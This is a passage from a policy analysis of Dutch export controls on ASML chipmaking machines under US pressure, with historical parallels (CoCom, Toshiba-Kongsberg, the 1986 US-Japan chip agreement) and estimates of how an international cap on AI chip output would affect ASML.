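The Dutch agreed to the first restrictions in private, whereas the MATCH Act is a public demand with a public penalty. A Dutch minister who tightened the rules in the spring of 2027 could hardly tell parliament that the Netherlands had decided on its own. This would be especially difficult for Sjoerdsma, who as an MP in 2022 asked why ministers had kept quiet about a deal with Washington.

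The Netherlands could still comply discreetly, because each version of the bill accepts policies with "the same practical effect" as formal controls. The Hague could refuse more licences without publishing a new rule, much as it did with the EUV machine in 2019. That would be harder to hide now, because MPs, investors and Beijing would be watching ASML's Chinese sales.

The deadline is tight by Dutch standards. In 2023, an order covering a much shorter list came into force 217 days after the January understanding. The ministry can move faster when it wants to, and in September 2024 it published its extension to the two older models one day before the change took effect. Servicing poses a legal problem as well as a practical one, because EU law gives the Dutch little power over repair work itself. They would probably have to refuse licences for parts and software instead.

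The two governments also trust each other less than before. After the Dutch agreed to restrict the better immersion machines, Washington asked them to stop shipments they had already licensed, then to end servicing, and then threatened them with tariffs over Greenland. Many in Congress think the Dutch have not kept their commitments, which is why the bill would have American officials keep checking how The Hague decides on licences. Those officials would also revise the lists of equipment and plants every year, so a Dutch government that matched the American controls in 2027 could face new demands in 2028.

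## Was the Dutch decision consent or coercion?

If the MATCH Act passes and the Netherlands then tightens its controls, few people will call that consent. The earlier Dutch decisions are harder to classify. Ministers told parliament that they had made their own security assessment, but a former Biden administration official told the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limit their exports only "under significant duress" (*Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). The official also described "hammers in the background", meaning American controls on foreign goods, which Washington was reluctant to use because of the diplomatic damage. The official is anonymous and may have wanted credit for the result, but this account is hard to reconcile with the ministers' version.

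### Three explanations

American evidence may have persuaded the Dutch that letting China have the machines was dangerous. If so, we would expect the government to have restricted whatever it judged dangerous, whether or not Washington had asked, and to keep the controls if American pressure stops. The lapse of the EUV licence in 2019 fits this explanation quite well, because Washington had just found that its own rules did not cover the machine, although one official did remind the Dutch that ASML needed American parts. The warnings from the Dutch intelligence services fit too. But each Dutch order on chip equipment from June 2023 to January 2025 followed an American rule or request about similar equipment. A government acting on its own conviction would probably have moved first at least once.

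The two governments may instead have struck a bargain in which each gave something up. If so, we would expect definite terms, some return for the Dutch, and Dutch anger if the Americans later asked for more. The Dutch did get a shorter list of restricted equipment than Washington had reportedly wanted, and time to deliver machines already on order. Washington had also restricted its own companies first. But most of what the Dutch received was a reduction in the American demand, which is a gain only if they would otherwise have had to meet the full demand.

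The remaining explanation is that the Dutch complied because they expected something worse. If so, they should have done just enough to avoid the penalty and resisted whenever the threat looked weak. Van Gerven made this case in March 2023, arguing that the Dutch could either agree to a deal and write their own rules, perhaps with some leeway, or watch Washington block ASML's exports by itself. CEPA described the Dutch at the time as eager to please their ally but resentful of what they saw as bullying. The explanation also fits 2024, when the Dutch listed two older models that Washington already controlled but published no ban on servicing after the July threat faded. It fits 2019 less well, because American officials had looked for a legal way to stop the EUV sale and found none.

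These explanations overlap, partly because the difference between an offer and a threat depends on the starting point. In September 2024 Washington let the Dutch take back the licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i if they put both models on their own control list. That was an offer compared with the day before, but compared with a year earlier, Washington had taken a power away from The Hague and then set a condition for returning it. China's commerce ministry blamed American coercion, as the South China Morning Post's *China blames US ‘coercion’ for new Dutch export controls* reported. Beijing had an interest in calling it coercion, but for these two models that is the better reading.

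The January 2023 understanding is more mixed. The Dutch shared enough of the American worry to find the request reasonable, bargained over its scope, and knew what Washington could do if they refused. The public record does not show whether they would have agreed without that knowledge.

### When is a threat enough?

A simple condition shows how these motives combine. An ally accepts a request if:

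C ≤ p × A + G

C is the ally's net loss from adopting the controls itself: lost sales and foreign retaliation, minus any security benefit it sees in them. A is the ally's net loss if Washington acts instead, and p is the chance that Washington will act after a refusal. G is the value of the American goodwill that the ally would lose by refusing. Persuasion lowers C, and if C falls to zero, Washington needs no threat. A bargain can lower C by narrowing the controls, or raise G by making American goodwill worth more. A threat works by raising p or A.

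The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose narrow controls would cost the ally 1, American action would cost it 4, and the chance of that action is 0.3. The threat is then worth:

0.3 × 4 = 1.2

That is more than 1, so the ally accepts even if it places no value on goodwill. If Washington instead asks for broad controls that would themselves leave the ally 4 worse off, the threat is still worth only 1.2, and the ally refuses unless the goodwill at stake is worth at least 2.8. The table shows two more cases.

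| Request (illustrative numbers) | C | p | A | p × A | Is the threat enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow controls | 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Broad controls | 4 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | No |
| Broad controls, American action certain | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Only just |
| Controls that Washington already applies | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |

A doubtful threat can therefore win narrow controls but not broad ones. Consistent with this, the Dutch government accepted the first restrictions, which threatened little of ASML's Chinese business, but resisted a servicing ban, which would have put far more of it at risk. This does not prove that the threat decided the matter in 2023, because the government could have accepted so small a loss out of goodwill or conviction.

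The last row of the table represents September 2024. If the Netherlands had refused, the two older models would still have been subject to American licensing. The extra 0.2 in A represents the loss of control over the licences. Even a small value on that control made a Dutch listing worthwhile.

The risk of Chinese retaliation makes broad requests even harder for an ally to accept. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, notes that an ally can sometimes escape retaliation by pointing to American policy. It loses that excuse if it adopts the controls itself. If retaliation raised the cost of the ally's own broad controls from 4 to 4.5, the ally would refuse even if it were certain that Washington would otherwise act at a cost to the ally of 4, because it would do better to let Washington act and take the blame.

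Agreeing can also invite the next request. If the ally in the first example expects later demands to add 0.3 to its losses once it agrees, its total loss from narrow controls is 1.3, and the threat is no longer enough to make it agree. Dutch ministers may not have thought this way in January 2023, but they have had reason to since, because the request to stop servicing machines came fifteen months after they had agreed to restrict new ones.

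The condition treats a government as one person, although Dutch ministers disagreed among themselves in 2024. It also treats p as a known number, but ministers can only guess how much trouble Washington is willing to cause itself.

### One chokepoint behind another

The size of A depends on ASML's place in the chip supply chain. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, offer the best-known account of how such positions give states power. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (which they call the panopticon effect) or to cut others off (the chokepoint effect), provided that the state's own laws and institutions let it give the hub orders.

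ASML is a chokepoint for Chinese fabs, and the Dutch government has authority over it. But ASML depends on light sources from San Diego, which are under US authority, and Washington used that dependence to gain influence over ASML. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines the term as exploiting a network position for a bargaining advantage. Here the United States gained that advantage over an ally as well as a rival.

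Farrell and Newman tested their argument on bank messaging and the internet, not on chips. In the banking case, which is the closer parallel, they found that the United States and its allies could cut other countries off as long as they agreed with one another. In the internet case, Washington could collect information without allied consent but lacked the domestic institutions to cut anyone off. With ASML, Washington had the institutions, in the form of its export rules, but only part of the authority it needed.

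The theory is better at explaining why Washington could press the Dutch than why the Dutch gave in on some points and not on others. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that such power lasts and think chokepoints work best before the target has adapted. They also expect a state that controls a chokepoint to extend its sanctions further than the chokepoint requires, which makes its partners reluctant. The MATCH Act supports their second point, since it covers even i-line machines.

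### How CoCom held together

The United States faced the same problem with its allies in the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, it and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The committee met in secret in Paris and added a product to its list only if every member agreed. Like the understanding of January 2023, CoCom was not based on a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno explain that the lack of a treaty suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

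Accounts differ on how freely the allies joined in. Bown stresses that they depended on Marshall Plan money, so the early lists mostly reflected American interests. Mastanduno (1988), in *Trade as a strategic weapon*, finds that the United States showed more restraint. In early 1950 officials at the Commerce and Defense Departments suggested coercing the allies if top-level talks failed. The State Department opposed coercion, and its view became American policy. In 1951 Congress tied American aid to allied compliance but let the executive make exceptions, after senators had set aside a bill that would have allowed none.

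The Korean War did more to persuade the allies, because it made a Soviet attack on Western Europe seem possible. When that fear eased, the Americans made what Mastanduno calls a tacit exchange, in which CoCom cut its lists from 474 items to 252 in 1954 and the allies improved their enforcement. Shared fear and then a bargain seem to have mattered more than threats in those years. But an ally that needed American money would have taken the 1951 law seriously even if nobody applied it, so American officials' restraint does not rule out coercion.

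### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's worst public scandal began in April 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer equipment to control them. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) recounts that each machine could shape ship propellers along nine axes at once. CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that these had two. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, where they helped produce propellers that made Soviet submarines much harder to track.

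Toshiba had turned the Soviets down but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, changed its mind after learning that French firms were breaking the rules by selling similar equipment. An ally's compliance depended on what other allies were doing as well as on what it thought of the Soviet Union. Liesje Schreinemacher had the same concern in 2023 when she wanted other countries to list whatever the Netherlands listed.

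The affair became public in 1987. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and both houses voted for sanctions on the companies. The Reagan administration opposed the sanctions. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), the White House argued that the real problem was weak national export controls and that it was up to allied governments to strengthen them.

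Those governments took substantial steps while Congress was threatening sanctions. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, far more than the $15,000 court fine that enraged Congress. Japan also amended its export law so that the trade ministry could restrict exports for international security, a change the National Academies rank among the most significant since the law was enacted in 1949. In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed to enforce their rules more strictly and to shorten their list of controlled products, much as they had in 1954. Officials hoped this would dissuade Congress from imposing sanctions, according to Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*.

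Congress still passed a law in August 1988 that punished both companies and allowed sanctions against any foreign firm that broke CoCom's rules in future. But Congress had to soften the penalties because the American military needed some of the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. ASML has similar protection today, since American chip companies need its machines.

Bown argues that the new penalties put CoCom itself at risk, because the more severely Washington could punish a violation, the less willing an ally would be to add another product to the list. In the bargaining condition, harsh penalties for breaking an agreement raise C, the cost of joining it. Nobody can tell whether allies would have resisted new listings, because the Soviet bloc collapsed soon afterwards.

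The Toshiba Machine case resembles the MATCH Act in that Congress threatened and allied governments had to respond. But Toshiba Machine had deceived its own government and broken rules that Japan had accepted, whereas ASML's sales of immersion machines were legal and the argument was over which rules the Netherlands should adopt. Tokyo could punish Toshiba Machine without giving up authority, which made American pressure much easier to accept.

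### Japan's parallel decision

Washington made the same request of Japan and the Netherlands in 2022. According to CSIS, it wanted both countries to prevent backfilling and to stop exporting advanced lithography machines to China. *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), from the Polish think tank OSW, notes that Tokyo Electron, like ASML, uses American technology, so Washington could threaten both countries.

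| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Announced controls | 8 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 |
| Controls in force | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Equipment covered | Better immersion machines, some deposition equipment, EUV pellicles | 23 types, including cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and inspection equipment |
| Alliance with the United States | NATO | Bilateral treaty, with American bases in Japan |
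| Higher law on exports | EU Dual-Use Regulation | None |
| Direct dispute with China | None | Territorial dispute |

Japan also required licences for every destination and avoided naming China, although it simplified licensing for 42 friendly countries and regions. Its list of controlled equipment was longer because Japanese companies make many more kinds of chip equipment than Dutch ones, so the same promise not to replace American suppliers covered more products. The longer list therefore does not show that Japan was more willing than the Netherlands.

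Japan also agreed, and it belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, so neither membership can have been necessary for agreement. EU law left the Dutch government free to decide quickly, but that does not explain why it decided as it did.

The two cases cannot show whether persuasion or pressure mattered more, because both countries had grown more worried about China, both faced the same American rules, and both agreed. Separating these causes would require an ally that faced the threat of American rules without sharing the worry about China, or the reverse. The two decisions also depended on each other, since neither government wanted its companies to lose sales to the other's, so they should count as less than two independent pieces of evidence.

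South Korea offers limited evidence that depending on the United States for defence is not enough to make an ally write its own restrictions. It relies on American protection at least as heavily as Japan does, yet Lind and Mastanduno report that it has adopted no chip export controls of its own, and its companies follow the American ones. But South Korea also makes less of the equipment that China cannot replace, so Washington had less need to ask it for controls.

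Lind and Mastanduno write that Japan also balked when Washington wanted to extend the controls to chemicals, a major Japanese export to China. Like the Dutch, Japan accepted controls that cost it fairly little and resisted costlier ones.

### Does agreement under threat last?

The allies once restricted trade with China more tightly than they do today. In 1952 CoCom's members began to control trade with China more strictly than trade with the Soviet Union, a policy known as the China differential. Gray recounts in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* that Japan, under "intense pressure" from the American defence secretary, Robert Lovett, promised to follow American embargoes. The Korean War ended in 1953, and by 1957 the differential was gone.

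The European allies, whom the war had frightened into stricter controls, also lost interest in them, so agreement based on shared fear was no more durable in this case than agreement under pressure. Gray concludes that allies put up with strict controls while a threat felt immediate and returned to their commercial interests once it receded.

CoCom lasted for decades longer, but its members applied its controls less strictly than its lists suggest. In the 1970s they, including the United States, requested thousands of exceptions a year. An ally that has agreed reluctantly can likewise keep a rule in force but grant licences generously.

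The Dutch controls have lasted more than three years, but nothing has really tested them, because the Dutch intelligence services still consider China a threat and American rules would still cover many of the same machines if the Dutch repealed theirs. The threat of American rules could weaken with time if companies redesign their products to avoid American parts. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where foreign companies did this and the American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005.

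Bown considers American controls on allied companies "unsustainable" in an alliance of democracies, because Dutch and Japanese leaders have to convince their own voters that a restriction serves their security. This is one reason governments care so much about issuing licences themselves. A Dutch minister who decides on each application can approve a harmless sale, defend a refusal as a Dutch judgement, and relax or tighten the policy as circumstances change. The minister also keeps something to offer in later talks with Washington or Beijing.

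Licensing and servicing also provide information, a modest version of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. According to Domino Theory, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that if the company stopped servicing its machines in China, it would no longer know where they were or what they were used for.

China can blame whichever government refuses an export license. The Dutch accepted that risk in September 2024 when they took on licensing for two ASML models that Washington was already restricting. If ministers had cared only about avoiding Chinese anger, they would have left the refusals to the Americans.

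## What would an output cap ask that export controls did not?

Every restriction the Dutch have accepted since 2019 limited what Chinese fabs could buy. An output cap would limit how many AI chips anyone could make, including ASML's big customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The Dutch government would have to help run a limit on production, which is not what export law is for. Researchers have published several plans for caps, but most would require much less of ASML than the word "cap" suggests.

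### The published proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed plan, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large-scale AI training and puts all but the smallest groups of AI chips under inspection.

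Under Article VI of the draft, a new technical body would track every AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre, and any fab it could not track would have to stop making AI chips. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". This cap is optional, and the draft gives no number for it. It would leave room for replacing ageing chips and for modest growth in approved uses. Its purpose is to stop a country from building up capacity inside the agreement and then leaving to develop superintelligence quickly.

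The draft is stricter about machines than about chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but any sale of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues give the sensible reason that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas chipmaking equipment can produce chips for many. Under this rule, ASML would need approval from both Washington and Beijing to deliver an EUV machine to Taiwan. The Netherlands would have no vote unless the Council admitted it, which the draft allows for because it would consider countries with particular leverage over AI development.

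Two gaps in the draft matter a good deal to ASML. Members would normally refuse to sell equipment to non-members, and the draft expects Taiwan to declare that it will follow the rules rather than sign. ASML therefore could not normally supply Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, unless the Council treated it as a member. The draft also lets members trade freely in equipment for advanced non-AI chips, but an EUV machine can make both AI processors and phone chips. A still unwritten annex would have to define AI chipmaking equipment. Depending on the definition, the Council could control nearly all of ASML's EUV sales or only some of them.

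*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) is a list of options rather than a treaty. They include restricting access to EUV machines, inspecting fabs to check that they stay within a cap on chip output, and shutting fabs down, with satellites and electricity meters used to confirm the shutdown. The cap appears only as an example of what inspectors might check.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes monitoring of chip production without a cap on output. Companies would document each transfer of components along the supply chain, and inspectors would check that each fab's capacity matches what was declared and that it makes nothing unauthorised. Members would also share a list of countries to which exports of AI chips and major components need a licence from an international authority. If that requirement covered lithography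 machines, the Dutch government would lose the power it was keen to recover in September 2024, when it replaced Washington as the licensing authority for two older ASML models.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found production caps in only two, the MIRI draft and a 2025 plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Only those two also include export controls on fab equipment. Six of the eight would track chip production, which would require a lot from fabs but little from the companies that equip them.

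Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips would work, and that in the worst case governments could halt production altogether, because so few companies make leading-edge chips, high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines. They also consider a secret fab for the most advanced AI chips infeasible today. But they assess only whether the technology would work, and leave out the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that the Dutch dispute was almost entirely about.

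### How the two requests differ

| | Export controls on ASML, 2019–2025 | Output cap |
|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it limits | Chinese fabs | Fabs everywhere |
| What ASML gives up | Part of one market | Growth in all its markets |
| Effect on China | Holds it back | May bind it on the same terms as the United States |
| What officials check | Machines leaving the Netherlands | Chips leaving fabs in other countries |
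| Who decides | The Dutch government and, for some machines, Washington | Under the MIRI draft, an international council |

When ASML lost sales to China, it could sell to other customers, and the AI boom gave it plenty. Under a worldwide cap, it would have nowhere else to sell. But ASML could no longer complain that competitors might take the business it gave up, because no other company makes EUV machines and a cap on chips would affect every toolmaker's customers.

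An output cap would also need a different justification from export controls. Dutch ministers defended the existing controls by warning about Chinese espionage and military power, which are not reasons to refuse a machine to a fab in Taiwan or Arizona. To justify a cap, ministers would have to argue that too many AI chips are dangerous whoever owns them. A policy based on that belief would fit the label "country-neutral" much better than the 2023 controls did.

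If China signed an agreement to cap chip output, it would have less reason to punish the Netherlands for carrying it out. The MIRI draft would also normally let members buy AI chips from each other, which would benefit China because Washington now restricts sales of the best ones. American officials who see chip controls as a way to stay ahead of China would have to give up much of that aim.

A cap that excluded China would be simpler to negotiate but hard to defend, because allied fabs would hold back while Chinese fabs expanded as fast as their equipment allowed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips, and it built that chain without EUV machines. Controlling ASML's exports would slow the chain's growth, but only inspectors inside Chinese fabs could confirm that China was respecting a cap.

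An output cap would face a legal problem because the Dutch government controls exports, not output. EUV machines already need a licence for any destination outside the EU, so a minister could in principle approve only a fixed number each year, but that would limit machines rather than chips. A general quota on sales to friendly countries would also look much more like trade policy, which belongs to the EU, than a national security measure. The EU Dual-Use Regulation gives no one the power to set how many machines ASML builds, let alone how many chips a Taiwanese company makes. The Netherlands could help prevent new fabs from opening outside an agreement, but the governments of countries with fabs would have to enforce the cap.

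### How much of ASML's business would a cap touch?

ASML expects total sales of €44–45 billion in 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Customers are raising their forecasts mainly because they expect more investment in AI. According to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026), ASML's planned supply will not fully meet their demand in 2027 and 2028.

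ASML has decided to stop reporting orders each quarter, as Techzine's *ASML bookings nearly double expectations on AI demand* noted, so the latest figures are from the end of 2025. In the final quarter, ASML took orders worth €13.2 billion, including €7.4 billion for EUV (ASML, 2026). Its backlog was €38.8 billion, including €25.5 billion for EUV, according to MarketBeat. The EUV portion equals about two years of EUV sales at the 2025 rate.

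A cap would affect ASML's EUV business most directly. EUV sales were about €11.8 billion in 2025, or 48 percent of the company's machine sales. ASML expects them to grow by more than 45 percent in 2026, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That would take them above €17 billion, nearly twice what ASML expects to earn from all its business in China. Not all EUV sales depend on AI, since the same machines make chips for phones and computers. But a cap would also affect some sales of immersion machines and upgrades, because AI chips need those too.

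ASML can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise that capacity by 30 percent for 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. It has the same plans for immersion machines, starting from about 130. The Beethoven package is meant to keep this expansion in the Netherlands, and an output cap would undercut the reason for that spending.

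Even a cap that took nothing away from chipmakers could cost ASML a lot, because fabs buy new machines mainly to increase their output. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2026 that the world had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Suppose there are 275, that they all make AI chips and that each lasts 20 years. (Only the number of machines is based on an estimate.) If a cap froze output, fabs would need new machines only as replacements:

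275 / 20 ≈ 14 a year

ASML would therefore sell 14 machines a year instead of 65. Patel quotes a price of $300–400 million per machine, so ASML would lose roughly $15–20 billion a year in revenue. The MATCH Act, by comparison, puts up to $9 billion at risk. If the cap let output grow by 10 percent a year, fabs would need about 41 machines.

These figures overstate the loss, since other chips also need EUV and fabs would want newer machines for new generations of chips. But they show why a ceiling on growth hurts a machine maker much more than its customers. A cap would also tend to raise AI chip prices, and the companies allowed to make or sell the chips would collect the extra profit, while ASML would sell fewer machines.

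A cap on chip output set near what ASML's planned machine production could support would not reduce the company's sales at first, because it already cannot make enough machines to meet demand. But a cap that generous would hardly limit anyone else either.

### From machines to chips

To set a ceiling by controlling machines, governments would need to know how many chips each machine can make. A wafer goes through an EUV machine once for every layer that needs EUV light, so the number of wafers that one machine can fully process in a year is:

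wafers per year = wafers exposed per hour × 8,760 hours × share of time in use / EUV layers per wafer

Patel says that an advanced 3 nm wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, of which 20 use EUV. (Older kinds of machine print the rest.) In practice, he says, a machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and is available about 90 percent of the time:

75 × 8,760 × 0.9 / 20 ≈ 29,600 wafers a year

The table shows that the answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table's rated speeds come from *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, by van Gerven.

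| Case | Wafers exposed per hour | Share of time in use | EUV layers | Wafers per machine per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D at rated speed, 70% use assumed | 160 | 0.7 | 20 | 49,000 |
| NXE:3800E at rated speed, 90% use | 220 | 0.9 | 20 | 86,700 |
| Patel's working figures | 75 | 0.9 | 20 | 29,600 |
| Patel's figures with poor upkeep (assumed) | 75 | 0.6 | 20 | 19,700 |

Patel's speed is less than half of either machine's rating. One likely reason is that the rating assumes a particular dose of light, and a machine slows down when a layer needs more. ASML rates an older model, the NXE:3400C, at 170 wafers an hour, but at only 135 when the dose is 50% higher. Patel's figure is therefore a better guide to what fabs achieve, though it comes from an industry analyst's rough calculation rather than published measurements.

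The next step is from wafers to chips. The largest area that the machine can expose at once measures 26 by 33 millimetres, according to ASML, or 858 square millimetres. Big AI chips come close to that size. A wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. A standard approximation subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge:

70,700 / 858 − (π × 300) / √(2 × 858) ≈ 60 chips per wafer

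One machine could therefore expose enough wafers for about 1.8 million of the largest chips a year, before subtracting defective ones. That is an upper limit, because AI systems also need many other chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* notes that the central processors and some networking chips in Nvidia's new Rubin systems also use 3 nm wafers, and the memory needs EUV too.

Patel's own method counts all of these. He estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity filled with Rubin chips needs 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of memory. Together they take about 2 million EUV exposures. One machine makes about 591,000 exposures a year:

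2,000,000 / 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines for each gigawatt of chips per year

Patel rounds this to 3.5. One EUV machine can therefore support nearly 0.3 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, an earlier AI chip, so 0.3 gigawatts would run about 300,000 of them. Newer chips do more computing for the same electricity, so the machine would add more computing power each year than those 300,000 H100s provide.

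ASML's deliveries are a useful warning of how fast the world could expand chip production, but counting them would be a poor way to enforce a precise limit. At its rated speed, the NXE:3800E could process almost three times as many wafers as a machine working at Patel's pace. A fab can also switch a machine from phone chips to AI chips without buying anything from ASML. A treaty that capped chip output at a specific number would therefore need inspectors to count the chips at the fabs.

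### Why stopping new machines would not cut output

Even if governments agreed to stop all deliveries of EUV machines, the existing 250 to 300 could support roughly 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030, according to Patel. Actual AI output is far lower than 70 gigawatts because the machines also make memory and processors for other products. Patel doubts that AI can take much more capacity from phones and computers, but a government could not count on that if AI chips became scarce and expensive.

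A halt to deliveries would work slowly because ASML delivers few machines each year compared with the number already in use. Patel expects about 700 EUV machines in the world by the end of the decade. With no deliveries after early 2026, there would be about 275, or 60 percent fewer. Fabs could then make much less in 2030 than they otherwise would, but their current output would not fall. It would keep rising for a while, since ASML takes its machines apart for shipping and needs many months to reassemble and test them at the customer's site, so machines delivered before the halt would still be coming into use.

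Fabs could also get more output from the machines they already have. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that the business of upgrading installed machines had grown surprisingly strongly, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter, 28 percent of total sales. If upgrades made 275 machines 10 percent faster, the gain would equal about 27 extra machines, or two-fifths of what ASML can build in 2026. Nordqvist points out that the rest of the factory has to keep pace, so fabs would not get the full benefit. Still, fabs could easily get around a cap that restricted new machines but ignored upgrades.

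Limits on servicing could close that gap and, unlike a halt in deliveries, could also reduce output. Withholding upgrades would only keep a machine at its present speed, but withholding repairs and spare parts would lower the share of time it is in use. If that share fell from 90 to 60 percent, the machine would process a third fewer wafers, as in the last row of the table.

The disagreement over China's fabs shows how hard it is to predict how quickly this would happen. Withholding updates could even help a fab at first. In 2019 ASML's EUV machines were available about 75 percent of the time on average, but about 85 percent for customers who took fewer updates, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*.

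A servicing ban is also too crude to keep a cooperative fab at an agreed level. A machine that breaks down without servicing stops making phone processors and memory as well as AI chips, and ASML would let down its best customers. The ban makes more sense as a penalty for a fab that exceeds its limit or refuses to admit inspectors. ASML would then keep servicing any fab whose chips the inspectors could count.

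## Which American levers would work for an output cap?

The United States has pressed an ally into cutting its chip production before. In 1986 Japan promised to stop selling memory chips too cheaply, and within six months its government was telling companies to make fewer of them. The agreement is the nearest precedent for an output cap, though nobody designed it as one. Washington secured it mainly by threatening tariffs, which played no part in the Dutch restrictions.

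### The agreement of 1986

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory. American chipmakers complained in 1985 that Japan was dumping chips (selling them below a fair price) and that its market was closed to them. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, describes how these complaints gave American negotiators their leverage. In March 1986 the Commerce Department announced preliminary dumping margins of about 20 to 109 percent on newer types of DRAM. Permanent duties would follow in the summer unless the two governments settled. In May the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if the talks failed. In June an American negotiator, apparently bluffing, told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate. Japan gave in on 30 July.

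The alliance with Japan restrained the Americans. The National Security Council opposed any trade action against a strategic ally, and some Pentagon officials wanted to keep buying cheap Japanese chips.

The *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (GATT, 1986) sets no limit on output. (GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.) Japan agreed to monitor the costs and prices of the chips its companies exported, and to act to prevent sales below fair value in the United States. Both governments said they meant to avoid policies that stimulated "inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity". This was a promise about subsidies, and companies remained free to add capacity. The agreement ran for five years, and either side could leave on 60 days' notice if emergency talks failed.

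A secret letter added that the American industry expected foreign companies to win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. The US government treated the figure as a commitment, but the Japanese government denied having made one. People later disagreed in a similar way about what the Dutch had promised in January 2023.

### How Japan cut production

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had to raise export prices, but it had no legal power to make a company produce less. It published demand forecasts and asked companies to keep their output close to them. It also controlled export licences, which Japan required under the CoCom rules on trade with communist countries. In January 1987 MITI began requiring licences for shipments worth more than 50,000 yen, down from 1 million yen. Some licences then took up to three months, and Irwin notes that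 companies that did not cooperate could face unexpected delays. The Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American company, was reportedly one of the least cooperative.

Accounts of the cuts differ. Irwin writes that MITI recommended a reduction of 10 percent in February 1987. A Japanese government paper quoted by a GATT panel gives larger cuts from the last quarter of 1986, of 23 percent in the first quarter of 1987 and 32 percent in the second. Japan wrote that paper in April 1987 to convince the United States that it was keeping its word, so it had a reason to make the cuts sound large. All these figures are what MITI asked for, and the companies' actual cuts may have been different.

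American officials believed that Japanese companies were still dumping chips in other countries. The CIA lured sales agents of one company, Oki, into selling chips in Hong Kong below the agreed prices. On 17 April 1987 Ronald Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, the first such retaliation against Japan since World War II. Officials chose goods that Americans could mostly buy from other suppliers.

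The tariffs worked. According to Irwin, they persuaded Japanese companies to follow MITI's directives more closely, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased. American pressure had given the ministry authority over the industry that it lacked under Japanese law.

The European Community complained to GATT that the scheme restricted exports and raised prices for European buyers. Japan replied that its requests were not legally binding. In 1988 the panel ruled that the requests differed from binding measures "in form rather than substance", because companies had strong reasons to comply and the system depended on the government. It found that Japan had unlawfully restricted low-priced exports to countries other than the United States. In March 1989 Japan said it would collect data on export prices only after shipment, according to *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan,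 1989). The ruling suggests that governments could not protect a cap from a trade complaint by keeping it informal, though it did not forbid limits on production as such.

### Who gained from scarcer chips

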